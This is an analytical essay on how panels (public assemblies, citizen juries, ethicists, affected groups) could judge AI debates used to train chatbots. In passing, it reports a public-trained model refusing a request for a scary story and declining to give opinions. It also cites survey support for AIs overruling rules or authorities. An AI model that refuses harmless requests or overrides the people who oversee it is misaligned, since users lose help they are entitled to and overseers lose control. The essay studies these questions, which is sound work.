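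The public model showed less social bias on BBQ, a test that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. Its bias scores were lower on all nine dimensions: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary between runs. A model that has learned to avoid taking sides may also do well on such a test for that reason alone.

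A test of political opinions supports that suspicion. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political views. The model trained on the public's principles matched every group, from very liberal to very conservative, two to three percentage points less closely than the in-house model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People with different politics had agreed that a chatbot should be impartial, and a model trained on that principle tends not to answer questions that divide them.

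The public model answered more directly when the evidence was clear. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why it was not, while the in-house model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. The public model also refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because of the principle about being least scary. The people who voted for that principle were probably not thinking of requests for scary stories. The researchers suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour next time, and letting them discuss the statements.

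### Alignment assemblies and the Global Dialogues

Collective Constitutional AI was one of a series of exercises that the Collective Intelligence Project calls alignment assemblies. An earlier one, in June 2023, had OpenAI as its "committed audience", meaning it agreed to discuss the results and respond to them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes how, over two weeks, a demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what mattered most to them in making AI safe and added their own.

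The top-ranked statement was about not relying too heavily on systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Participants cared more about good governance in general than about any single risk, and worried least about overbearing regulation. Six of them then met OpenAI staff.

OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* presented the pilot as input for model evaluations and release criteria. The project recommended, among other things, that companies develop evaluations for overreliance and publish data on how people use their systems. Its summary identifies no change that OpenAI made as a result. The exercise also asked participants to prioritize risks, but a ranking of risks does not determine what a chatbot should do when two good considerations conflict.

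In May 2023, OpenAI offered grants for experiments in democratic input, and in January 2024 it formed a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work, as Malay Mail (2024) reported. Grant recipients had trouble recruiting people across the digital divide and producing a coherent result from diverse views, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*.

The Collective Intelligence Project expanded beyond the United States with its Global Dialogues, which ask stratified samples of people about AI and use AI tools for translation and facilitation. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. The questions included what AI systems should be allowed to do and how much people trust them. For example, 28% would let an AI system overrule existing rules or authorities when its own calculations favour doing so, and 58% thought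 AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

According to the project, organisations including Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the UK and US AI safety institutes have used its results to test assumptions and choose what to evaluate. The organiser also reports that governments drew on the results in advisory reports and procurement planning. These are the organiser's own claims, and they are too general to link a particular answer from participants to a particular change in a model.

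A smaller exercise by the same organisation comes closer to choosing a panel by outlook. It recruited about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States to define political bias in an AI system. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for evaluating the replies, and reported consensus across the political groups was over 70%. The exercise compared participants by political outlook, which was not a recruitment criterion in Collective Constitutional AI. But the participants were defining neutrality, and people who disagree about an issue can still agree on what a neutral answer looks like.

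For 2026, the project planned to add panels that it would survey repeatedly and to build tests of whether AI systems are truthful and impartial. It has also used data from the Global Dialogues to test how well models reproduce the views of different demographic groups. A model standing in for a human panel would need this kind of test.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each saw between five and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different replies, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

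Participants had to choose between actual replies, which is closer to judging a debate than voting on principles is. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

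The 80% agreement may be partly due to the model's training rather than the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the model that applied the Spec had learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a set with more prompts about politics or sex would presumably have produced a lower figure.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI revised its guidance on generating political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single replies without considering risks such as mass political persuasion or the safety of children. That is a fair objection to the method, but it also means that participants had an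 advisory role and OpenAI made the decisions, including on the most contested proposals. OpenAI also did not ask participants afterward whether the changes were what they had meant.

The survey focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) took up part of that task with the same participants. They had ranked replies and also rated six suggested criteria for a good reply to each prompt, on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The researchers published a full version of the results, which keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that conflict, and a core version, which keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible with each other.

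One of their examples shows what the shorter, core version leaves out. A manager tells the chatbot that women are too emotional for leadership and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. In the full version, participants on balance wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold him. The core version omits both and keeps four compatible points. The chatbot should warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage advertising for men only. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should pass moral judgment on its user, but a developer who trained on the core version would not know that the question had come up.

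Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. Unlike group-aware consensus, it selects criteria by their average rating, so larger groups have more influence, and a different panel could choose a different set of four.

They also checked whether the criteria predicted what people would choose later. On 140 of the prompts, 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries ranked fresh replies. Both groups preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

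So criteria from one panel worked about as well for another. This is weak evidence that the choice of panel made little difference. The three replies to each prompt were an earlier favourite and two rewrites of it, so they may not have differed on the points that divide people. Also, a score that is right 60% of the time for both panels could be wrong about different replies for each panel.

### The Brussels citizen jury

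The online exercises involved many people, each for a short time. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes the opposite approach, a citizen jury of about 20 Brussels residents selected to be representative. The jury considered how a hypothetical AI system should allocate electricity during a brownout, when there isn't enough for everyone. The researchers wanted to know which households the system should put first and what it must never do.

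The jurors learned about the subject from expert witnesses, deliberated with facilitators, and then made decisions together. The organisers used short fictional scenarios and AI-generated images to help the jurors picture the situation. The sessions produced 24 hours of transcripts. The jurors drew up a ranked list of households, a ranked list of values, and conditions for putting those values into practice.

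The ranking of households is the main difference from Collective Constitutional AI. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be fair, but a ranking requires someone to decide whether, for example, a hypothetical household with a home dialysis machine comes before one with a newborn baby. The jurors also had time to hear each other's reasons, unlike participants in the Polis exercise.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise their own method. The jury included people whom technical experts usually leave out, and helped them make sense of the issue. But the format narrowed the problems that jurors could raise, discouraged some ways of reasoning about them, and risked producing the same generic principles that experts write. The scenario already assumed that supply would fail and that software would make the choices. An external organisation recruited the jurors and ran the sessions, but the researchers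 influenced the question, the scenario and the choice of witnesses.

A panel of 20 is also too small to estimate what a population thinks. If a question divides the public evenly, the jury's split has a standard error of 11 percentage points before discussion begins, and discussion may then bring jurors' views closer together. The system was hypothetical, so there was nothing yet for the jury's conclusions to change.

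### From principles to verdicts

These projects show that a developer can recruit 1,000 people, collect tens of thousands of votes from them and use the votes to change a model's behaviour through training without reducing its abilities. But none of the participants gave a verdict after reading the best case for each of two opposing answers, as a panel judging AI debates would.

People who vote on a principle may not have thought about what it would require. The Polis votes are more like the Japanese pension poll taken before deliberation than the one taken after. Reading a debate might weaken some of the consensus in the Polis votes, for instance if a debater explained what "as truthful as possible" would mean for a frightened patient to people who favour that principle. It might also produce new agreement.

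Group-aware consensus would also work differently with debate verdicts, because each judge picks only one answer, whereas a person on Polis can agree with two conflicting statements. If 30% of a group picks "tell", the other 70% picks "withhold". Whenever the choice of panel could reverse the majority, most people with one outlook pick one answer and most people with the other outlook pick the other. Each answer then has the support of less than half of one group, so its group-aware consensus is below 0.5. A developer who used a cut-off of 0.723 would therefore get no training signal from any of those debates.

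No signal may be better than one that depends on who was recruited, but if the developer discards the debate, the chatbot's reply to the patient will depend on the rest of its training. Using Polis before the debate would be more promising. Its participants write the statements, so one of them might propose asking the patient how much she wants to know, which two debaters with assigned positions might never suggest. The developer could then add that answer to those being debated.

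The other gap is that none of these exercises put the same questions to two panels chosen to differ in moral outlook. The closest comparison is between the public's constitution and Anthropic's, which overlapped by half and produced models that were equally capable but differed in bias scores, tone and willingness to answer. Some of those differences must come from the procedure rather than from who wrote the rules, because the two groups worked in different ways. Anthropic drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public wrote short statements and kept those that both opinion groups liked.

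A clean test would repeat the process with two samples chosen to differ in outlook, keeping the seed statements, moderators and cut-off the same. It would also need an estimate of how much the result varies by chance. Researchers could make that estimate without recruiting anyone, because Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes. They could divide the 1,002 participants into random halves, use each half's votes to select statements, and count the principles that appear on only one list.

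## Professional ethicists and the idea of moral expertise

Hospitals and governments often take hard moral questions to professional ethicists rather than the public, and an AI developer could recruit ethicists to judge debates. They might be moral philosophers at universities or bioethicists who advise doctors and regulators. The case for choosing them is that they are better at moral questions than other people, but they could be better in several ways, and not all of those ways help to settle what a chatbot should do.

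### What ethicists might be better at

An ethicist may know more moral theories and arguments than other people, be better at spotting bad reasoning, or reach correct moral verdicts more often.

Lillehammer (2003) makes a modest case for bioethicists based on their knowledge. They have mastered ethical concepts and positions and understand how these relate, so they can make a debate better informed. In the debate about the dying patient, an ethicist would know that a right to hear a prognosis is different from a duty to hear it, and that people can waive their rights. If a debater treated the right and the duty as the same, many lay judges might not notice, but the ethicist probably would.

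There is also evidence that people with philosophical training tend to reason well. *One Way To Do Philosophy* describes a sample of 4,000 people in which those with such training did up to three times better on tests of reflection. One of these tests consists of short maths problems that have a tempting wrong answer. A developer recruiting judges doesn't need to know whether philosophy teaches people to reason well or attracts people who already do.

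*How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) separates these abilities from the ability to reach true verdicts. A "weak moral expert" knows several moral positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. A "strong moral expert" knows which position is correct and so reaches true conclusions. Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers are generally weak experts but doesn't assume they are strong ones.

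Weak expertise is enough to judge the quality of a debate. A lecturer can give a high mark to an essay whose conclusion she rejects, because she is marking how well the argument supports it. Similarly, two ethicists who disagree about the dying patient could agree that the debater for "withhold" argued better.

But scoring debaters on how well they argue doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. Both debaters may reason validly, one from a premise about autonomy and the other from a premise about family. A reward based only on the quality of argument will train better arguers, but it gives no reason to prefer either answer when both sides argue equally well. Judges who have to pick an answer must decide which premise matters more, and ethicists are better at that only if they are strong experts.

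### Singer's argument and Archard's objection

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer challenged the view, then common among other philosophers, that nobody is an expert in morality, least of all moral philosophers. His reasoning can be extended to support panels of ethicists.

1. Some moral conclusions are better founded than others.
2. On a hard question, reaching a well-founded conclusion takes information, careful reasoning and a check on one's own biases.
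3. Moral philosophers know moral concepts and arguments better than most people and have more time to think about them.
4. So they reach well-founded conclusions more often.
5. They keep this advantage when they judge AI debates.
6. The judges who are most likely to be right should supply the training signal.

Singer argued for the first four steps. The last two are what a developer would have to add.

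Singer's example of a hard question is whether to eat meat. Anyone answering it needs to know how much animals suffer, how farms treat them, and how giving up meat would affect people's health and the world's food supply. They then have to combine these facts with their moral views, while watching for bias from their own liking for meat. Singer allows that honesty and charity are often simple, but says they require thought when they conflict.

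*Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar, 2021) supports the fourth step with a thought experiment. An average person is wondering how much she should give to charity, and she already has all the facts a philosopher would have. First she gets some of her best hours each week to think about the question. Then she gets access to everything philosophers have written about it, along with the skill to evaluate their arguments. Finally she presents her ideas to other people with the same advantages, who raise objections until her view stands up. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that each change makes her more reliable, and moral philosophers already have all three advantages.

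This is persuasive about mistakes such as missing a consideration or favouring oneself, but less so about how much weight each consideration deserves. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) report Christopher Cowley's argument that the main arguments on both sides of the euthanasia debate are well known, and that a philosopher who concludes that one outweighs another is relying on intuition like everyone else. The prognosis debate is similar. Even *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014), which replies to Cowley and holds that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, finds this expertise useful in only a relatively limited class of cases.

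Debate also weakens the fifth step. Two good debaters give any judge much of what Lohmar gives his average person, such as new considerations and answers to objections. The more thorough the debate, the less an ethicist gains from having read the literature beforehand. She would still have an advantage when both debaters miss something important, or when one makes a bad argument and the other doesn't notice.

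Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, objects to the fourth step. He argues that modern moral philosophy ultimately rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by, so philosophers have no special command of moral knowledge. If a theory implied that cruelty for fun was acceptable, most philosophers would give up the theory. Archard rejects four other common reasons for doubting that philosophers are moral experts, including the extreme disagreements between them and the lack of a clear way to identify an expert.

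Gordon's reply in the same journal, *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (2014), rejects this argument. Priaulx and colleagues think Archard goes wrong by defining expertise as knowledge that some people have and others lack, which rules out any competence that everyone shares. But people can share a competence and still differ in how good they are at it. For example, nearly everyone in a country speaks its language, but some are much better editors than others. On this account, ordinary people have moral expertise too, and philosophers may be specialists among them.

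So Archard's premise doesn't establish his conclusion, because people who start from the same precepts can reason from them well or badly. It does suggest a test for an ethicist who claims to have found a better answer. If her theory rests on precepts that everyone accepts, she should usually be able to show other people why her answer follows. Archard himself thinks philosophers should advise and "coach" others until they can see for themselves why one judgment is better.

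### Taking a moral verdict on trust

If an engineer tells you that a bridge can carry your van, nobody will think less of you for driving across without checking her calculations. But if an ethicist tells you to hide a prognosis from your mother and you do it without knowing why, many people feel that something has gone wrong, even if the advice was good. Sreenivasen (2023) finds wide agreement among philosophers that accepting moral advice is in some way flawed, even among those who think it is sometimes permissible, though they disagree about what the flaw is.

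One explanation, which Mintz-Woo attributes to Alison Hills, is that people who do something only because someone else says it is right don't earn full moral credit, since they haven't grasped the reasons for it. Another is that we can't tell whom to trust, because nothing exposes a bad ethicist the way a collapsed bridge exposes a bad engineer.

Everyday cases suggest that there is sometimes little wrong with relying on someone else's moral judgment. Paulina Sliwa, who defends moral advice, imagines a couple who ask their siblings whether it would be all right to ask the richer pair of parents to pay more towards the wedding. Few people would object to the couple seeking this advice. But part of what they want to know is factual, such as how the parents would react, so the example may not show that they are trusting anyone's moral judgment.

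A chatbot trained on a panel's verdicts also gets conclusions without the reasons for them. Few people think a chatbot earns moral credit, so the lack of reasons matters little in that respect. But reasons also help with new cases. Someone who knows why one patient should hear her prognosis can work out what to do when the next patient is confused or is fourteen. A model trained only on which side won might instead learn some other feature the winning answers shared, such as medical detail. Developers could also train it on the ethicists' reasons, but they would have to test whether that helped.

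When the learner is a machine, the difficulty of telling whom to trust falls on the developer, who has to choose the ethicists and has no independent way to check their answers.

The issue of deference also comes up again when someone uses the finished system. A son who asks the chatbot whether to hide his mother's prognosis, and does what it recommends, is deferring to a panel he can't question and may not know exists. If the chatbot instead gives him the considerations on each side, he can weigh them himself. Mintz-Woo proposes a similar role for philosophers, who would explain what follows from different moral positions and leave people to compare them in light of their own values.

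### Order and framing effects in philosophers

Even without agreed correct answers to moral questions, researchers can check whether an ethicist's verdict changes for reasons she herself would consider irrelevant, such as which of two cases she read first.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed judgments in all three groups by similar amounts. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) looked for conditions under which expertise would help. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

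Participants read two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In "Switch", someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other version was either "Push", in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or "Drop", in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

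On average, participants rated Switch 3.2 (slightly good) when they read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. They gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time if Switch came first and 45% of the time if Push came first. Order affected philosophers' ratings about as much as other people's, and the study was large enough to detect even a small difference between the two groups. Asking participants to reflect doubled the median time they spent on the first case, from 49 seconds to 98, but didn't reduce the order effect.

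The second test used a well-known puzzle about risk. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same choice described by how many would die. The table shows the results for the first such puzzle each participant read, along with how often philosophers gave the two trolley cases the same rating.

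| Participants | Judgment | First version | Second version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Prefer the gamble | 32% (lives saved) | 79% (deaths) | 47 points |
| Non-philosophers | Prefer the gamble | 43% (lives saved) | 83% (deaths) | 40 points |
| Ethics specialists | Rate trolley cases the same | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) | 30 points |
| Other philosophers | Rate trolley cases the same | 42% (Switch first) | 52% (Switch second) | 10 points |

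The evidence is too weak to conclude that ethics specialists are less stable than other philosophers. The comparison includes only 99 specialists, it is one of several the researchers made, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance. But the researchers found no kind of expertise that reduced either effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, changed their answers as much as anyone.

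Some of these changes might be reasonable. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second puzzle each person read just as much, and that experts should have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

The evidence is mixed on whether the order of cases affects which general principles people endorse. In the 2012 study, it affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. The larger study didn't reproduce this effect, with endorsement at 59% in one order and 62% in the other. However, philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face did depend on whether they had read Push or Drop,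 while other people's views did not detectably change.

Other researchers have looked for different biases. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested actor-observer bias, a tendency to judge an action differently depending on whether you imagine yourself or someone else doing it. Philosophers showed about as much of it as other people, but in the opposite direction. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) found that experts' answers about free will were still linked to their personality. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the original findings about order. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann got the most favourable result for ethicists when they tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too,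 but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage.

*Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* argues that philosophers get enough feedback to improve their intuitions, contrary to the charge that they never find out when those intuitions are wrong. But that feedback comes mostly from other philosophers. The superforecasters who inspired the idea of "superjudges" learned from whether their predictions came true, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Feedback from colleagues may lead an ethicist to agree with them more without making her judgments more accurate.

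These studies don't show that a lay panel would be steadier. The comparison group in 2015 was highly educated and did no better than the philosophers, and none of the studies asked anyone to evaluate a written debate. Mintz-Woo thinks the biases affect philosophers' verdicts about cases more than their skill in checking arguments, which would leave weak expertise intact. The findings do give developers a reason to show each judge the debates in a different random order, since a judge who has just ruled on the worried father may see the dying patient differently from one who reads her case first.

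### Which ethicists?

Philosophers also disagree widely with each other. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers collected answers from nearly 1,800 professional philosophers, mostly in the English-speaking world. Asked about the main theories of ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do, deontology from duties and rights, and consequentialism from the outcomes of actions. If only one of these theories is correct, most respondents preferred a wrong one.

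People who disagree about moral theory don't always disagree as much about cases. In the same survey, 63% would divert the trolley and 13% would not, while 56% would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five and 22% would push him. So a panel of ethicists could reach a clear majority on some debates even if its members gave different reasons.

On other debates, the result will depend on whom the developer invites. Suppose that 85% of deontologists, 55% of virtue ethicists and 40% of consequentialists would tell the dying patient her prognosis. These rates are invented, and real ones might be closer together, since a consequentialist may think that concealment destroys trust in doctors. A panel with the survey's mix of theories would then vote 60% for "tell". If 70% of the panel were deontologists and the rest were evenly divided, that share would be 74%. If 70% were consequentialists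 instead, it would be 49%, and a majority would favour "withhold".

Ethicists' views vary with their training and tradition as well as with the moral theory they hold. In the earlier version of this example, 80% of ethicists were assumed to put the patient's autonomy first. That might be true of bioethicists trained in the United States, where patient autonomy has long been a central principle. The share would probably be lower on a panel that included scholars of Confucian ethics, many of whom give the family a larger part in medical decisions.

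A developer who wants to avoid choosing between schools of thought could draw ethicists at random, but would first have to decide who counts as an ethicist. A list of philosophy professors leaves out hospital chaplains and religious scholars who advise families on the same questions. It also reproduces the profession's demographic make-up. Only a third of all participants in the 2015 experiment, which included philosophers and non-philosophers, were women.

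Quotas that matched the survey would give each theory seats in proportion to its popularity among philosophers, but that popularity isn't evidence that a theory deserves so much influence over a chatbot unless philosophers' opinions tend to be correct. If the quotas were equal, the developer would decide which theories get one. Members of the public have a claim to be heard whether or not they are experts, but the case for including ethicists depends on their being right more often than other people.

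### Knowing better and having authority

The sixth step in the case for ethicist panels would be open to dispute even if ethicists reached better verdicts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people may know better which ones they are, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop smoking, but that doesn't give her the right to confiscate his cigarettes.

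Estlund thinks that authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the moral experts are. Even if education improves judgment, he argues, educated people may share a bias that cancels the benefit, perhaps one nobody has identified. People can reasonably object to rule by experts on this ground without proving that the bias exists. The same objection could be raised against a panel of ethicists, most of whom have spent their careers in universities.

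Most defenders of moral expertise would reply that they want ethicists to advise, not to rule. Priaulx and colleagues argue that much of the resistance to moral expertise comes from confusing it with authority. They read Singer as claiming that philosophers are better placed to reach sound conclusions, not that everyone else must accept them. Gordon is an exception. He says that others should follow moral philosophers' advice, but admits that he gives no specific argument for this.

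A panel's verdict is advice to the developer because the developer is free to reject it, and can also read the ethicists' reasons or ask for a second opinion. Once the developer uses the verdict as a training signal, the system being trained cannot reject it, because training includes no step at which the system could decide that the ethicists were wrong.

Estlund, though, is concerned with authority over people, and this depends on what the chatbot does. When it gives the son its opinion and the reasons against that opinion, he can treat them like advice from a friend. When it refuses to help the worried father read his daughter's messages, he can't argue it out of the refusal, but he may find another tool. The dying patient is in the weakest position if the chatbot has learned to withhold her prognosis. She can't weigh the ethicists' reasons, and she has no cause to ask anyone else unless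 she suspects that the chatbot is hiding something.

A developer could keep the ethicists' role advisory by giving them work that weak expertise qualifies them for. The ethicists could mark invalid steps, ambiguous terms and missing considerations in each debate, and other judges could read their notes before choosing an answer. This would resemble Archard's coaching. The ethicists would still have some power, because judges may follow a hint about which side the annotator prefers. To test for that, the developer could have ethicists with opposite views annotate the same debate and check whether the judges' votes depend on whose notes they read. Another way to divide the work would be for the public to set the aims and experts to write rules that serve them.

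## Affected communities and the claim to a say

When a chatbot shows the worried father how to read his sixteen-year-old daughter's messages, she loses some privacy, although she took no part in the conversation. Neither a panel of ethicists nor a sample of the adult public would include anyone her age. Many people think those affected by a decision should have a say in it. A developer who agreed would recruit parents and teenagers to judge the debate.

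Democratic theorists call this idea the all-affected principle. As Fung and Gray (2024) put it in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. They trace the principle to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave it its best-known modern form in 1970, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it might extend the vote beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results matter so much to them.

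### Who counts as affected

The panel's make-up depends on what "affected" means. Suppose that after the debate, 65% of parents and 25% of teenagers think the chatbot should help the father (these figures are also invented).

A narrow definition covers only people who are subject to someone's decisions, as citizens are subject to their government's laws. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, treats this as a separate principle. He illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the Legislative Assembly. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to citizens is the people whose requests it can refuse. That includes the father, but not his daughter unless she also uses the chatbot. A panel of parents who use it would give "help" 65%.

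Another definition covers the people whose situation the decision actually changes. Lagerspetz adds that only harm can create a right to take part, and that disapproving of how other people live shouldn't count as harm. Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article that this definition is circular, because who is affected often depends on which option wins.

In a simplified version of the father's case, helping him harms only his daughter and refusing him harms only him. Whichever answer the panel chooses, most of the people entitled to decide would have chosen the other. If the panel votes "help", it harms teenagers, so only teenagers should have voted, and 75% of them would have said "refuse". If it votes "refuse", it harms parents, so only parents should have voted, and 65% of them would have said "help".

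Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. In the father's case, that means both parents and teenagers, and a panel with equal numbers of each would give "help" 45%. But there are seldom only two possible decisions. Lagerspetz explains that anyone who spends a dollar or an hour on one thing could have spent it on something else, so everybody has a possible interest in how it is used. Goodin accepts this and concludes that, ideally, almost every person on earth would have a vote on almost every decision made anywhere.

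On that reading, the affected community for any debate is the whole world, and a panel drawn from it is just a representative sample of humanity. Goodin admits that this is impractical and suggests getting as close to the ideal as we can. Lagerspetz objects that we have no way to measure closeness. If the whole world can't decide, a nation isn't necessarily a better choice than a single town. People adopted the principle to work out where to draw the boundary, and they can't use it for that in this form.

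Drawing the boundary too widely can let unaffected people outvote affected ones. Goodin argued that it wouldn't, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a vote with 1,000 affected people and a million unaffected ones. Even if the million voted at random, the gap between their yes and no votes would typically be about 1,000, so 1,000 affected people who all agreed would still lose about one time in six. People also don't vote at random on matters that don't concern them; Lagerspetz mentions prejudice, mistaken interests and "nosy" preferences about other people's lives. If 50.1% of the million voted against the affected group, the group would lose even if it were united.

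The principle can be read more narrowly. Goodin's later chapter, *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), ties a say in government to how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain people's interactions are. Applied to a chatbot, this would favour a teenager whose parents consult it every week over someone it might affect once. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the definition based on actual effects, but argues that the principle mainly specifies to whom decision-makers owe a justification. On his view, the developer would owe the daughter reasons, whether or not anyone like her had judged the debate.

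### Who decides who belongs

Somebody has to choose between these definitions. A developer could put the choice to a vote, but would first have to decide who could vote, and a vote on that question would raise it again. Theorists call this the boundary problem. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of a Stockholm referendum on congestion charges. Only people who lived in the city could vote, although many others commuted there from the suburbs. A referendum on whether to include the suburbs would have raised the same question of who could vote.

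Some theorists have concluded that democratic theory can't solve the problem. Arrhenius is more hopeful because he separates ideals from practical decision methods. An ideal can help compare methods even if nobody could follow it directly. Used this way, the all-affected principle counts against a panel of parents that includes no teenagers, though it won't produce a list of panel members.

Existing panel members are poorly placed to decide whom to add. Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were not eager to extend it to others. The developer will usually have to decide whom to include at first, but it could publish its reasons and ask people who were left out whether they object.

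### The claim of those who bear the cost

There are two arguments for putting affected people on a panel. The moral argument is that people who bear the consequences of a decision have a stronger claim to make it, even if they are no wiser than anyone else. The epistemic argument is that they know things other judges miss.

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains the intuition behind the moral argument, which is that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can barely control. If stakes are unequal, it seems natural to give more of a say to those with more at stake. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects their interests.

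Goodin and Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power and letting each person decide how to spread it across decisions. This could suit a panel that judges hundreds of debates. A teenager might use most of her votes on privacy questions, and the developer wouldn't have to measure anyone's stake. But some people would use their votes on what annoys them about other families.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the moral argument. Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, as well as anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, yet nobody thinks the suitors should get a vote.

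In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz (2024) tests several ways to rescue the principle. Counting only people's most important interests doesn't help, because marrying the person you love is one of them. Weighting votes by stake would still give suitors a small vote on whom someone marries, when they should have none. A defender could make an exception for personal choices, but organisations raise the same difficulty. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined, so applicants with a vote on admissions would probably have admitted themselves. Stilz concludes that we need to know what people and groups have a right to decide for themselves before we ask whom their decisions affect. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* similarly objects that arguments from the principle don't specify what is wrong with being affected.

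Carens (2024), in *Membership within and beyond Borders*, agrees that the suitors have no claim to a vote, but thinks the example hides a limit on the woman's choice. When Nozick published it in the 1970s, the law didn't allow her to marry another woman, so she could choose only from options that other people had restricted. Similarly, a developer who offers a debate panel only "help" and "refuse" has already decided that the chatbot won't suggest the father talk to his daughter.

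Nozick's point applies to every kind of panel. If a dying patient has a right to hear her own prognosis, nobody is entitled to vote on it by virtue of being a relative with a stake, having a philosophy degree or being chosen in a random sample. Stilz includes personal privacy among the rights that a democratic vote can't override, but this doesn't settle the daughter's case, because parents have some authority over a sixteen-year-old and people disagree about where it ends. A developer could keep clear rights out of the debates and use panels for questions like this one, where the limits of a right are in dispute.

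### Judging one's own cause

A developer might object that panels of affected people would be judging their own case, which courts don't allow. Parents may vote for access because they want it, and teenagers may vote for privacy because they have something to hide.

A defender of the moral argument can reply that these votes are supposed to reflect people's interests, because people are given a vote partly so that they can protect themselves. But this reply works only if everyone with a serious stake is represented. If the panel were all parents, they would be deciding their own dispute with someone who had no representative on it.

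Neutral judges are also hard to find. An adult without children may still have strong feelings about how other people raise theirs, and a developer has a commercial interest in pleasing whoever pays for the chatbot, who is more likely to be the father. Removing interested judges can leave a panel of people whose biases are harder to see.

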